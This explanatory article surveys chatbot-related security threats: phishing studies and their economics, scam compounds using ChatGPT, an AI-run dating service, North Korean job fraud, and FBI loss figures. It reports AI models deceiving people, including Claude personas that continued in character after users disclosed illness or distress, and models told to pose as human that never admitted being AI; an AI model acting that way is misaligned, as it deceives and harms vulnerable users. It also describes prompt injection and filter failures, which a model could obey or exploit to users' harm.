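# Security threats from ChatGPT-style language models: malicious text and code, scams, exposed personal data and imperfect content filters

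## How chatbots create security threats

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to continue text by training on very large amounts of it. This lets it answer questions, write letters and produce computer code. A chatbot is an LLM that a company offers to the public as a service. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Its rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The company that runs a chatbot, or sells access to the model behind it, is called its provider.

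Criminals took an interest in ChatGPT within months of its release. *Beyond the Safeguards* (Derner and Batistič, 2023), one of the first surveys of its security, pointed to people on darknet forums who were already trying it out. Fluent text and working code are useful to both honest and dishonest people, a property known as dual use. Either a payroll office or a thief might ask a chatbot to write an e-mail that asks staff to confirm their bank details, and a provider that sees only the request often cannot tell which of them sent it.

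### From model to public service

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes several stages in building a chatbot. Developers first collect and clean text from across the internet. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and whenever its output is wrong, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. No one enters facts into the model one by one or can list afterwards what it contains. If the training text included a person's telephone number, the model may be able to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation.

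Post-training then turns this raw model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, and reward or penalise its own answers according to human judgements. The model also learns to refuse harmful requests during this stage. Because refusal is a learned tendency rather than a fixed rule, it can fail when a request looks unlike those in training.

ChatGPT is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. Before each conversation, the model receives standing instructions from the provider that set its role and limits. Content filters are all the measures against harmful output, both the model's trained refusals and classifiers, which are separate models that label a request or an answer as allowed or not allowed. The system also stores conversations, including anything users type or paste into them. OpenAI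 stated in 2023 that it removed details that identify people from ChatGPT website conversations before using them to improve its services. Derner and Batistič noted this statement but still advised users to keep sensitive data out of the chat.

Connected tools let an LLM search the web, read a mailbox or run commands on a computer. An LLM that uses such tools to carry out a task over many steps is called an agent. These tools also bring in text from strangers, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or e-mail, and the model wrongly follows them when it reads the text.

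Customers use a provider's model through accounts, which the provider can ban, and API keys. An API key is a secret code that lets a customer's software use the model. The provider bills the key's owner, so a thief who copies the key can use the model in the owner's name and at the owner's expense. An open-weight model requires neither an account nor a key, because anyone can download its files and run it. Its developer cannot recall it, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and no provider monitors what they do with it.

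### Tool, leak and bait

A chatbot can contribute to harm when attackers use it as a tool, when it leaks data, or when scammers use its well-known name to lure victims.

Criminals can use a chatbot to harm people who have never used one, such as when a fraudster has it write a scam message or an intruder has it write code for an attack. How much the chatbot matters in these cases depends on uplift, meaning how much more harm someone can do with the model than without it. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's investigators look for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. For example, a chatbot may not improve an experienced swindler's letters but may let the swindler send many more of them.

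Leaks of personal data harm the chatbot's users and sometimes people who have never heard of it. The data may come from the model's memory, stored conversations, or a mailbox or document store that the user has connected. A faulty setting can expose a conversation as fully as an attacker can.

Scammers can use ChatGPT's name as bait without using a language model. Derner and Batistič described fake ChatGPT applications for Windows and Android that promised free and uninterrupted access, then collected card numbers, passwords and contact lists or installed further malware (software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer). Better filters in ChatGPT would not protect people who install these applications.

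In real cases, one of these threats can lead to another. Anthropic describes criminals, suspected affiliates of the data-theft group ShinyHunters, who stole a victim's API keys from its software suppliers. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The stolen key gave them access to the AI tool, and the key's owner would have been billed for their use.

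### Six risks in 2023

Derner and Batistič identified six risks by reviewing existing research and manually entering requests into the 13 February 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5.

| Risk | What it covers | What the two researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Collecting facts about a company's systems and staff, or about one person, before an attack | A list of IT systems supposedly in use at a particular bank |
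| Malicious text | Phishing (deceptive messages meant to make the reader give up a password, money or access), disinformation, spam, imitation of a person's style | A plausible staff e-mail about a pay rise, suited to carrying an infected attachment |
| Malicious code | Faster writing of malware, disguised code, help for novices | Code to test for a known flaw in widely used software |
| Disclosure of personal data | Details from the training text; the private lives of public figures | Unconfirmed rumours about a politician |
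| Fraudulent services | Fake applications and websites that trade on ChatGPT's name | No experiment; earlier reports of such fakes |
| Unethical content | Racist or otherwise offensive output | Derogatory remarks about an ethnic group |

The first three rows cover the chatbot's use as a tool, the fourth covers leaks, and the fifth covers its use as bait. Unethical content fits less well with these threats because it is mainly a sign that a filter has failed.

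These were demonstrations of what was possible, and most were single examples. Nobody compared the chatbot's list of banking systems with what an hour of ordinary searching would have produced, and the researchers warned that such output needed checking. Even with its filters disabled, ChatGPT disclosed no private personal data in their tests. It repeated material about public figures and publicly available information about private individuals, some of which it appeared to have made up. OpenAI added the newer GPT-4 to ChatGPT on 14 March 2023, and preliminary trials gave similar results, but the researchers did not test it extensively. They also cautioned that hand-crafted experiments may miss much of what real attackers do.

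Derner, Batistič and two co-authors later replaced the list with a grid in *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (2023; journal version August 2024). The grid sorts attacks first by target (the user, the model or a third party), then by which of three standard security properties they damage. Confidentiality means that only the right people see the information, integrity that nobody has altered it, and availability that the service works when someone needs it. The taxonomy excludes conventional break-ins to the provider's computers and tampering with the model's training code or weights.

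The grid includes attacks missing from the 2023 list. Someone can alter a user's question on its way to the model, slow the service for everyone with requests that take unusual computing effort, or feed it misleading conversations in the hope that the provider will train on them. Other placements are less convincing. The grid classifies information gathering as an attack on the model, specifically a form of membership inference, which means trying to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. But a thief who asks about a bank's software is targeting the bank, not the training data. Derner and colleagues also use "prompt injection" more widely, for any manipulation that makes a model do something unintended.

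Researchers reported that the risks of 2023 were still present with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024. They also observed that attackers can chain steps together, using facts about a company's staff to write a tailored phishing message that then gives them access to the company's network. In 2023, a person had to carry the output of each step to the next because the February version of ChatGPT answered one message at a time and had no access to live information.

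AI agents now do much of the work that attackers once did themselves. In most of the computer intrusions that Anthropic described in September 2026, the AI carried out or coordinated the work, from scouting the target to copying out the data, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 80% had misused Claude Code, a programming agent. According to TechTarget, researchers from Anthropic and the telecommunications company Verizon found that fewer than 2.5% of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. The six headings of 2023 therefore still describe fairly well what attackers want from a chatbot, but a single agent may now work through several of them in one operation.

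### Where the evidence comes from

Those findings rest on what a provider saw on its own service. Providers' reports on banned accounts are one of four kinds of evidence about chatbot misuse, along with security firms' data, controlled experiments and crime statistics, and they give the closest view of what attackers ask for. But a provider can't see what people do with competitors' chatbots or with open-weight models run at home, and it chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers just two influence operations, which are efforts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Selections like these show that a kind of misuse exists but not how common it is.

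Counts of bans are no better a measure of frequency. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI risks, explains that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. The counts also mix harm that may have happened with harm the bans prevented.

Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 based on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add their components instead, so an account that produced working malware can score well above zero without a known victim. This is sensible for a provider that wants to catch trouble early,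 but it means the rise reflects how worrying the activity looked rather than how much damage it did. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Security firms work from the breaches they investigate and the messages they block. They see the results of an attack but seldom the attacker's screen, so they usually have to infer whether a chatbot played a part. Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) explains that about 31% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 study began with the exploitation of software flaws, which overtook stolen passwords for the first time. That figure covers all such breaches, with or without AI, but the headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* described them as breaches in which AI had helped the hackers. Verizon's material on AI also draws on data from accounts that Anthropic banned, so when the two companies agree on how attackers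 use AI, they are largely relying on the same data.

Controlled experiments are the best way to establish cause. Researchers give some participants a model and others none, or show people machine-written and human-written text, and compare the results. In one such study, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants who had talked with GPT-4o for five minutes mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time. This is good evidence that people struggle to recognise a chatbot, but weak evidence of how many would send it money. Tests of technical skill are an equally uncertain guide to what models can do in other settings. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking contest in 2025 but solved nothing in a professional one. Tests can also underestimate ability. Outsiders have reportedly drawn more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests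 had found, by surrounding them with better software. Results from 2025 also may not hold for later models.

Crime statistics measure reported harm, which the other three mostly cannot. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center gave AI its own section for the first time in its report on 2025. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses, out of more than a million complaints and $20.877 billion overall, or roughly 2% of the complaints and 4% of the money.

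The FBI said its AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The figures cover complaints that mentioned AI, which victims would not do if they never suspected its use. Many victims are too embarrassed to report anything. Some may also blame AI wrongly, and the figures can include cloned voices as well as chatbot text. There is only one year of figures so far, which is not enough to show a trend.

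## Phishing messages written with language models

In 2023, Derner and Batistič obtained a plausible staff e-mail about a pay rise from ChatGPT. People had written such e-mails by hand for decades, so the example is weak evidence that language models make phishers more capable. A language model changes phishing if it lets senders write in languages they do not know, tailor each message to its reader, or do either cheaply enough to make unprofitable campaigns profitable. It can also sustain a long conversation with a victim, which matters more in romance and investment scams.

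### Fluency, translation and tailoring

In 2025 OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose language and targets fitted the interests of Chinese state intelligence. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. The operators had ChatGPT draft short, polite messages that appeared to come from academics, industry contacts and conference organisers, in simplified and traditional Chinese, English and Japanese. They often returned to adjust the tone, use regional vocabulary or mention a particular institution. But they left implausible example contact details in the signatures, which an attentive reader could have spotted. They also used ChatGPT to write and debug their tools.

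OpenAI concluded that the operators had gained "incremental efficiency" and no new capability. The likely benefits were fewer language errors and quicker revisions. OpenAI's wider report on that period's bans, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes other groups that also fitted AI into their existing ways of working. The company has an interest in finding that its product added little. At least one account used an e-mail address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, but OpenAI does not say how many messages were sent or how many people were deceived. The operators also looked into automating mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead.

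### Delivery, fake pages and filters

Even with a well-written message, a phisher still needs working addresses, internet domains that mail systems have not blocked, and usually a fake page where the victim types in a password or card number. AI has made the fake pages easier to produce, though mostly through website builders rather than chatbots. TahawulTech's *Cybercriminals abuse AI website creation app for phishing* reports findings from Proofpoint, a company that sells mail security, that criminals used the AI website builder Lovable to create and host pages that steal passwords. Proofpoint said at the time that model-written e-mails and scripts had made "little impact".

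Mail filters judge a message by its sender, links, wording and resemblance to known attacks. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, argue that filters which look for known text become less effective when a model can write every copy differently. In a test by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, the wording of phishing e-mails was little help to a university's commercial filter, which flagged only 1 of 3,949 messages, some written by people and others by models. However, the messages shared a set of sender names, so a filter could have blocked them reliably once someone had noticed the pattern.

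Defenders can use the same models to screen incoming mail. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, caught 97.25% of the phishing messages in a set of 381 e-mails and raised no false alarms. But only 18 of the e-mails were genuine, far too few to estimate how often such a filter would block real mail. Screening a thousand e-mails cost between $3 and $9, depending on the model. A model that reads mail is also exposed to prompt injection.

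### What a cheap message earns

A hypothetical example shows why the cost of each message matters. Suppose that 0.5% of recipients respond and each loses $500, so the average message brings in 0.005 × $500 = $2.50. If a person researches and writes each message at a cost of $5, the sender loses $2.50 per message. If a language model does the same work for $0.05, the sender makes $2.45 per message, or $24,500 on ten thousand messages.

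The example assumes that the response rate stays the same when a model writes the messages. It could fall, because the model may write less persuasively than a person and readers may grow warier as more such messages arrive. The break-even response rate is the cost per message divided by the loss per victim, which is 1% for the $5 message and 0.01% for the $0.05 one. Responses could therefore fall to a fiftieth of the assumed rate before the cheaper campaign lost money. The same arithmetic helps to explain why criminals used to reserve spear phishing, in which they tailor a message to one person, for valuable targets.

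Heiding and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation for spear phishing. Their automated messages cost about five cents each, four for the model and one for replacing overused sender domains. Each message took one minute of human time, compared with 30 minutes for one written by an expert. To estimate income, they multiplied the share of people who clicked by the share of clicks that turn into money and by $136, an industry estimate of the income from one successful attack.

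If 2.35% of clicks make the sender money, a phishing message earns about $1.72 whether a model or an expert wrote it, because people clicked on both kinds equally often. The expert finishes two messages an hour and earns about $3.44, far below the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, which the study counts as the cost of the sender's time. The person running the automated tool finishes 60 an hour and earns about $66 an hour more than that wage. If only 0.6% of clicks make money, that person earns $11 an hour less than the average American wage, but still more than the global average of $2.25 an hour.

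Heiding and colleagues estimated that building the tool took 260 hours of skilled work and cost $16,120. They calculated that, for a sender on the global average wage, it would pay for itself after 9,878 targets at the middle rate and 45,860 at the low one. Both rates come from legitimate online marketing because the researchers found no credible figure for fraud. They also left out the time needed to turn a click into money. The saving in labour is therefore much better supported than the dollar profits.

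### Click-rate experiments

Researchers have counted clicks to test whether response rates hold. An early study led by Harvard researcher Fred Heiding, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), compared GPT-4's messages with ones that people wrote using a set of persuasion rules. His group's next experiment, which produced the profit figures, first appeared as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). In 2025 Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters on a test with older volunteers. Czybik and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment on the staff of a German university.

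| Study | Recipients | Clicks on generic messages | Clicks on the main model-written messages | Clicks on messages crafted by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* | 112 recruits | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 recruits from universities | 12% | 54%; 56% with human corrections | 54% |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers | Not tested | 11% of people; about 4.5% of messages | Not tested |
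| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university employees | 4.1% written by people; 3.7% by a model | 10.0%, tailored | 24.2%, tailored |

The first two rows suggest that models caught up with human experts between one study and the next, but the second study is too small to settle this. Each of its four groups had about 25 people, so a single click changed a group's result by four percentage points. The comparison was also uneven, because the automated messages drew on each person's projects, interests and acquaintances, while the experts' message used only broader facts such as a person's place and field of study. The model may have matched the experts because it had more detailed information about each person. About 40% of the people who received its messages said the personal detail had increased their trust, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

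Czybik and colleagues compared tailored phishing messages written by a senior security researcher with ones written by open-weight models, giving both the same information. The researcher wrote to 100 people, spending five minutes reading and two minutes writing for each. The models, which ran on the team's own hardware, wrote the rest of the messages. The researcher's messages had more than twice the click rate of the models' messages. The models were much cheaper, producing 4,010 messages in about 50 hours for roughly $120, or three cents each.

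These figures allow a rough check on the earlier profit estimate. If 2.35% of clicks each bring in $136, a 10% click rate yields about $0.32 per message, about ten times its cost. The handwritten messages would bring in $0.77 each, but the seven minutes of work each one takes would cost about $4 at the average American wage. Automated tailoring could therefore be profitable even at a click rate far below the 54% that Heiding and colleagues measured.

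Tailoring phishing messages with a language model probably raises the click rate by less than the near tripling that Czybik and colleagues report. They sent the tailored messages to staff who had information about them online, but sent most of the generic ones to staff who had none. When they sent generic messages to small samples of the first group, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, so the gain among comparable people was smaller. The messages also differed in subject. One generic message was a password reset much like those in earlier training exercises, while the tailored ones were mostly about conferences, collaborations and other university business.

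More information about a person did not make the messages more effective. About 12% of staff with short or medium-length profiles clicked on a tailored message, but only about 6% of those with the longest profiles did, barely more than the share who clicked on generic messages. The researchers found that the models paraphrased long profiles and strayed from their concrete details. People with a large public presence may also be more careful, but there was too little data on generic messages to confirm this.

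The study's conditions probably lowered the click rates overall. The university trained its staff regularly and had warned them that a phishing exercise was coming, and the models were weaker than the leading commercial ones. The university also let the test messages bypass its spam filter, which could have raised the rates, but this may have mattered little because the filter flagged few of the messages when the researchers tested it on them.

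The test with older volunteers had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the models made any difference. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication that carried the Reuters story, says that reporters chose the nine messages that seemed most likely to deceive from dozens written by five chatbots. This may have raised the click rate. The volunteers knew they were in a study of e-mails, which may have lowered it. Twelve volunteers each clicked on one of the 268 messages sent. By comparison, Proofpoint found that 5.8% of the millions of test messages its clients sent to their own employees in 2024 succeeded. The populations differ, but these figures are no evidence that the chatbots' messages were unusually effective.

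Click rates do not measure harm either. Heiding and Lermen describe the twelve volunteers who clicked as "compromised", but the link only took them to a page about the study, and nobody lost any money. The previous Christmas, one of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, had entered his card details after an e-mail claimed that he owed delivery fees, but his bank blocked the $200 charge. After a click, a victim can still have second thoughts on the fake page, a bank can stop a payment, and a second login step can make a stolen password useless. Click rates are useful for comparing messages sent to similar people, but estimating losses from them requires knowing how often these later barriers fail. Even one click can do serious damage, since a single stolen password may let an intruder into an organisation's network.

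### What mail-security firms see

Companies that filter mail see real attacks in far greater numbers, and they disagree about how AI has changed them. Proofpoint's *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026), published on 4 December, argues that the reality is "much sloppier" than warnings about more skilful attackers suggest. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that Selena Larson, a principal threat researcher at the firm, had made a similar case at a conference in Dublin the month before.

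Larson's main example is TA4903, a group that specialises in phishing and business e-mail compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a trusted contact to obtain money or information. The group used to impersonate American government bodies with sophisticated lures. Since it adopted AI tools, the text of its e-mails often doesn't match the subject line or attachment, and some e-mails are blank. Its AI-built websites are simple and look alike, which makes them easier to recognise. Larson also suspects that flawless regional grammar can make a message less believable, because real people misspell words. She accepts that AI has made campaigns faster and easier to scale.

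These are examples from casework, and Larson gave no figure for the share of AI-made phishing that is sloppy. Such a figure would be hard to obtain because analysts often recognise AI by its mistakes, so a well-made message can easily pass for human work. Some criminals also deliberately remove signs of AI. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a scam network that removed long dashes from ChatGPT's text, or asked the chatbot to leave them out, after online discussions had identified them as a possible sign of AI.

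Proofpoint has also promoted a rather different view. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) presented the firm's account of AI-written phishing that evades familiar warning signs, along with its own approach to detecting it. A month later, Larson dismissed the claim that AI automatically makes attackers better as "marketing nonsense". Careless and careful attackers may both exist, but the firm has a commercial interest in both accounts, because a new threat gives customers a reason to buy new products and reassurance that defence has not changed gives them a reason to keep the ones they have.

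Other vendors see a larger role for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Drives Doubling of Phishing Attacks in a Year*, the security firm Cofense recorded one phishing e-mail every 19 seconds in 2025, compared with one every 42 seconds in 2024, and said that AI was helping attackers work faster and on a larger scale. In ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*, the vendor Kaseya claims that criminals now generate malicious e-mails with AI by default. Poireault (2026) reports in *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally* that Proofpoint's own detections also rose, reaching 4.5 times the previous year's level in Europe and 1.5 times worldwide.

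Cheap translation could help to explain the steeper rise in Europe, but a count of blocked messages does not show who or what wrote them. The totals can also grow because a firm gains customers or improves its filters. Still, the number of phishing messages can rise while their quality falls. In the invented example, a sender who pays five cents a message could leave half of them blank and still make $1.20 per message.

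## Romance, investment and impersonation scams

Romance and investment scams depend on conversations that often last for weeks, whereas phishing can succeed with a single message. Someone has to answer the victim every day, remember details about their work and family, and stay in character until the victim sends money. Criminal groups have long hired or coerced large numbers of people to do this, but language models can now write many of the messages.

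### Contact, trust and payment

A conversational scam usually has three stages. The scammer first contacts many strangers, through advertisements, dating profiles or texts that appear to have gone to the wrong number, and drops those who seem poor or wary. The scammer then builds trust with the rest, often by posing as a romantic partner or a successful investor, and finally asks for money. Romance-baiting combines romance and investment fraud. Victims put money into a fake trading platform that shows invented profits and may let them withdraw a little. When they try to withdraw more, the scammers demand made-up fees or freeze the account.

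Impersonation scams can move through these stages much faster. A scammer posing as a police officer needs to alarm the victim, then demands payment of a fictitious fine. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) therefore defines the middle stage broadly, as provoking a strong emotion such as attraction, excitement or fear.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, described how scam compounds in Southeast Asia divide their work. They interviewed 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking. From late 2024 they also asked about AI, and all 34 people interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers routinely pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, or had it rewrite drafts in a particular tone or translate them into languages such as Arabic and Spanish.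 Fewer than 35% described trials in which one worker used a model to chat with several victims at once. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the answers may not hold for every compound.

In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on making contact with victims and building trust. Gressel and colleagues treat this as the share of scam labour that models could readily take over, though it comes from a single division. Senior staff handled the payment stage, which managers considered too important to leave to beginners. Nobody reported a scam that a model ran from start to finish. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to a commercial model. Even a model that costs far less than a paid employee may therefore not save a compound any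 money.

### Scam centres that used ChatGPT

In the cases that OpenAI published in 2025, scammers mostly used ChatGPT for translation and routine writing. One group, probably in Cambodia, produced job offers in six languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. The offers promised high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts (OpenAI, 2025). In a similar scheme, victims had to pay money before they could collect their supposed earnings (OpenAI, 2025).

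OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably originated in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. One network invited people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen members, all controlled by the scammers, were already discussing investments. One member posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had translated the conversation from Chinese in a single block. A centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT for office work, such as drawing up schedules, assigning desks and dormitory places, and managing accounts.

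By early 2026, one network had automated part of its conversations with victims. In this case, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", scammers who were very likely in Cambodia advertised a fake dating and escort service to young Indonesian men. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted. Human workers continued the conversation on Telegram, using ChatGPT and automated software. A "mentor" then pressed the victim to complete increasingly expensive tasks, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports listing each victim's "kill", the final payment they hoped to take.

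The "False Witness" network targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It used ChatGPT to create material for at least six fake law firms that promised to recover the losses. The scammers told victims they would pay nothing until they recovered their money, then demanded deposits, consultation fees or a 15% "service fee". Translation was again the most common use, including requests for replies in American English or in a lawyer's style. The network also used ChatGPT to produce forged bar association cards and attorney registration records, as well as confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking outside help. One of its websites impersonated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

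Some groups run several kinds of scam at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a network that probably operated in or around Poipet, Cambodia. Its members posed as romantic partners, investment experts, gambling companies and police, and used ChatGPT to generate images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. The accounts also held records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations appeared to refer to detention and escape attempts. Some of the people using the accounts may therefore have been trafficking victims.

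OpenAI knows little about what these networks earned. Messages from the "Date Bait" scammers suggested they were working hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, and messages from Poipet mentioned individual victims losing thousands. OpenAI could not verify either account. It also concluded that a scam's success depends heavily on how it reaches its targets, however much AI the scammers use. In "Date Bait", targeted advertising appears to have been a main source of victims.

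### A dating service with AI personas

A China-based app studio automated far more of the conversation. According to Anthropic, the studio built more than 20 dating apps for American users and advertised them as fully human, but Claude ran about three-quarters of the profiles in a user's feed. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most about 94 per person.

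A person typing one message a minute, eight hours a day, would send 6,720 messages in two weeks without a day off. At that rate, the studio would have needed roughly 350 people to match the personas' output, slightly more than the entire Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues studied.

The remaining quarter of the profiles belonged to real people whom the studio paid per message, video call and social media follow. They did things Claude could not, such as appearing live on video, which helped convince users that the apps were genuine. Their text came partly from another provider's smaller AI model, which suggested three replies for the worker to choose from.

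The studio made money while users chatted. Matching and messaging used up a quota, and users bought refills with in-app coins. A lonely user could lose money steadily without being asked for a large transfer. Anthropic does not estimate how much users spent, and the number of people contacted does not show how many lost money.

The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, whose users may know they are talking to software and enjoy it. The fraud lay in the advertisements that promised real people, the mixture of real and artificial profiles, and the payment system. None of this appeared in the messages Claude answered, which is one reason content filters can miss such a service.

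Some of the exchanges gave reason for concern, though they did not prove fraud. The instructions barred the personas from disclosing that they were automated and required them to deflect requests for photos or video calls and to follow a fixed sequence of conversational stages. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in character.

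Anthropic compares the network with a smaller case from 2025, in which someone ran a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers. Those scammers still had to find victims and carry on the conversations themselves. The app studio controlled the profiles, conversations and payments, and it used models from several providers for separate jobs. Anthropic saw no new technique for misusing a model in the studio's operation. The main change was its scale, which resold access to Claude helped the studio reach.

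### Can a model win more trust than a person?

The dating network shows that AI personas can keep thousands of conversations going, but not whether people trust them as much as they would trust a human scammer. Gressel and colleagues tested this by asking volunteers to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. One partner was a person and the other was an LLM agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, supported by GPT-4o. The agent kept summaries of earlier chats, delayed its replies, made small typos and restarted conversations that had gone quiet.

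Both partners followed a week-long plan based on real scam playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform. Of the 32 people who began the main study, 22 finished it.

The volunteers gave the agent higher overall trust scores than the human partner. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise in about seven of every thousand such experiments (p = 0.007). The agent did best on emotional trust and feelings of connection. It also scored higher on perceived reliability and a separate measure of online trust, but those differences could plausibly be due to chance. About 46% of volunteers (roughly ten people) installed the agent's app, and 18% (roughly four) installed the human's.

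The choice of apps may explain part of the difference in installations, because the agent recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so the experiment does not show that models outperform experienced scammers. Installing a free app is also much easier than sending someone thousands of dollars. Because the researchers asked everyone to chat daily, they could not measure how many people would have stopped replying to a stranger.

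The agent's advantage may have come largely from its attentiveness. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". A scammer would benefit from an agent that is always available, even if the model's wording were no better than a person's.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, since the volunteers had earlier explained away the agent's mistakes. It could also mean that people notice clues but do not act on them until given a reason to. The researchers also instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to pose as human, then asked them in five different ways, 20 times each, whether they were an AI. None of the responses disclosed that they were. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may behave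 differently.

### Remote jobs under false identities

Employers can also be targets of long deceptions. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies. Claude helped them invent professional histories, pass coding tests and do the daily work. Some seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. North Korea had previously spent years training such workers, so models may let it place more of them.

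The victim's loss is harder to define here than in a romance scam. The employer pays a salary and may receive usable work, but the money goes to a government under sanctions and a stranger gains access to the company's systems. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes applicants who use altered voices in online interviews and whose lip movements do not fully match the sound. It counted 691 AI-related employment complaints and almost $13 million in losses, but noted that the aim generally seemed to be access to private networks. The figures do not separate North Korean applicants from other employment fraud.

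### How much fraud involves AI?

AI-related complaints accounted for about 4% of the losses reported to the FBI for 2025, but the share varied between types of fraud.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business e-mail compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
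| Technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

Investment fraud made up about 71% of all AI-related losses. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to generate thousands of different conversations and fake videos of celebrities endorsing investments. The figures do not separate the losses from these two methods. The romance category also includes "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble.

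The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and the full $8.6 billion shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap alone can't show this, because it would also exist if most investment scammers used no AI. The interviews with scam workers are better evidence of undercounting. If compounds commonly use ChatGPT every day, models probably help write messages in far more than 2% of romance fraud. That would not make AI the cause of those losses, because a worker without ChatGPT could use older translation software or a prepared script.

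beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the Consumer Federation of America's estimate of losses in 2025, including those that victims never reported. The federation's total and its $6.3 billion figure for AI-enabled fraud are both about 7.1 times the FBI's corresponding figures, so the estimate adds little about AI's share. The federation appears to assume that victims report AI-related fraud as often as any other kind. If victims often fail to recognise AI, its figure for AI-enabled fraud would be too low.

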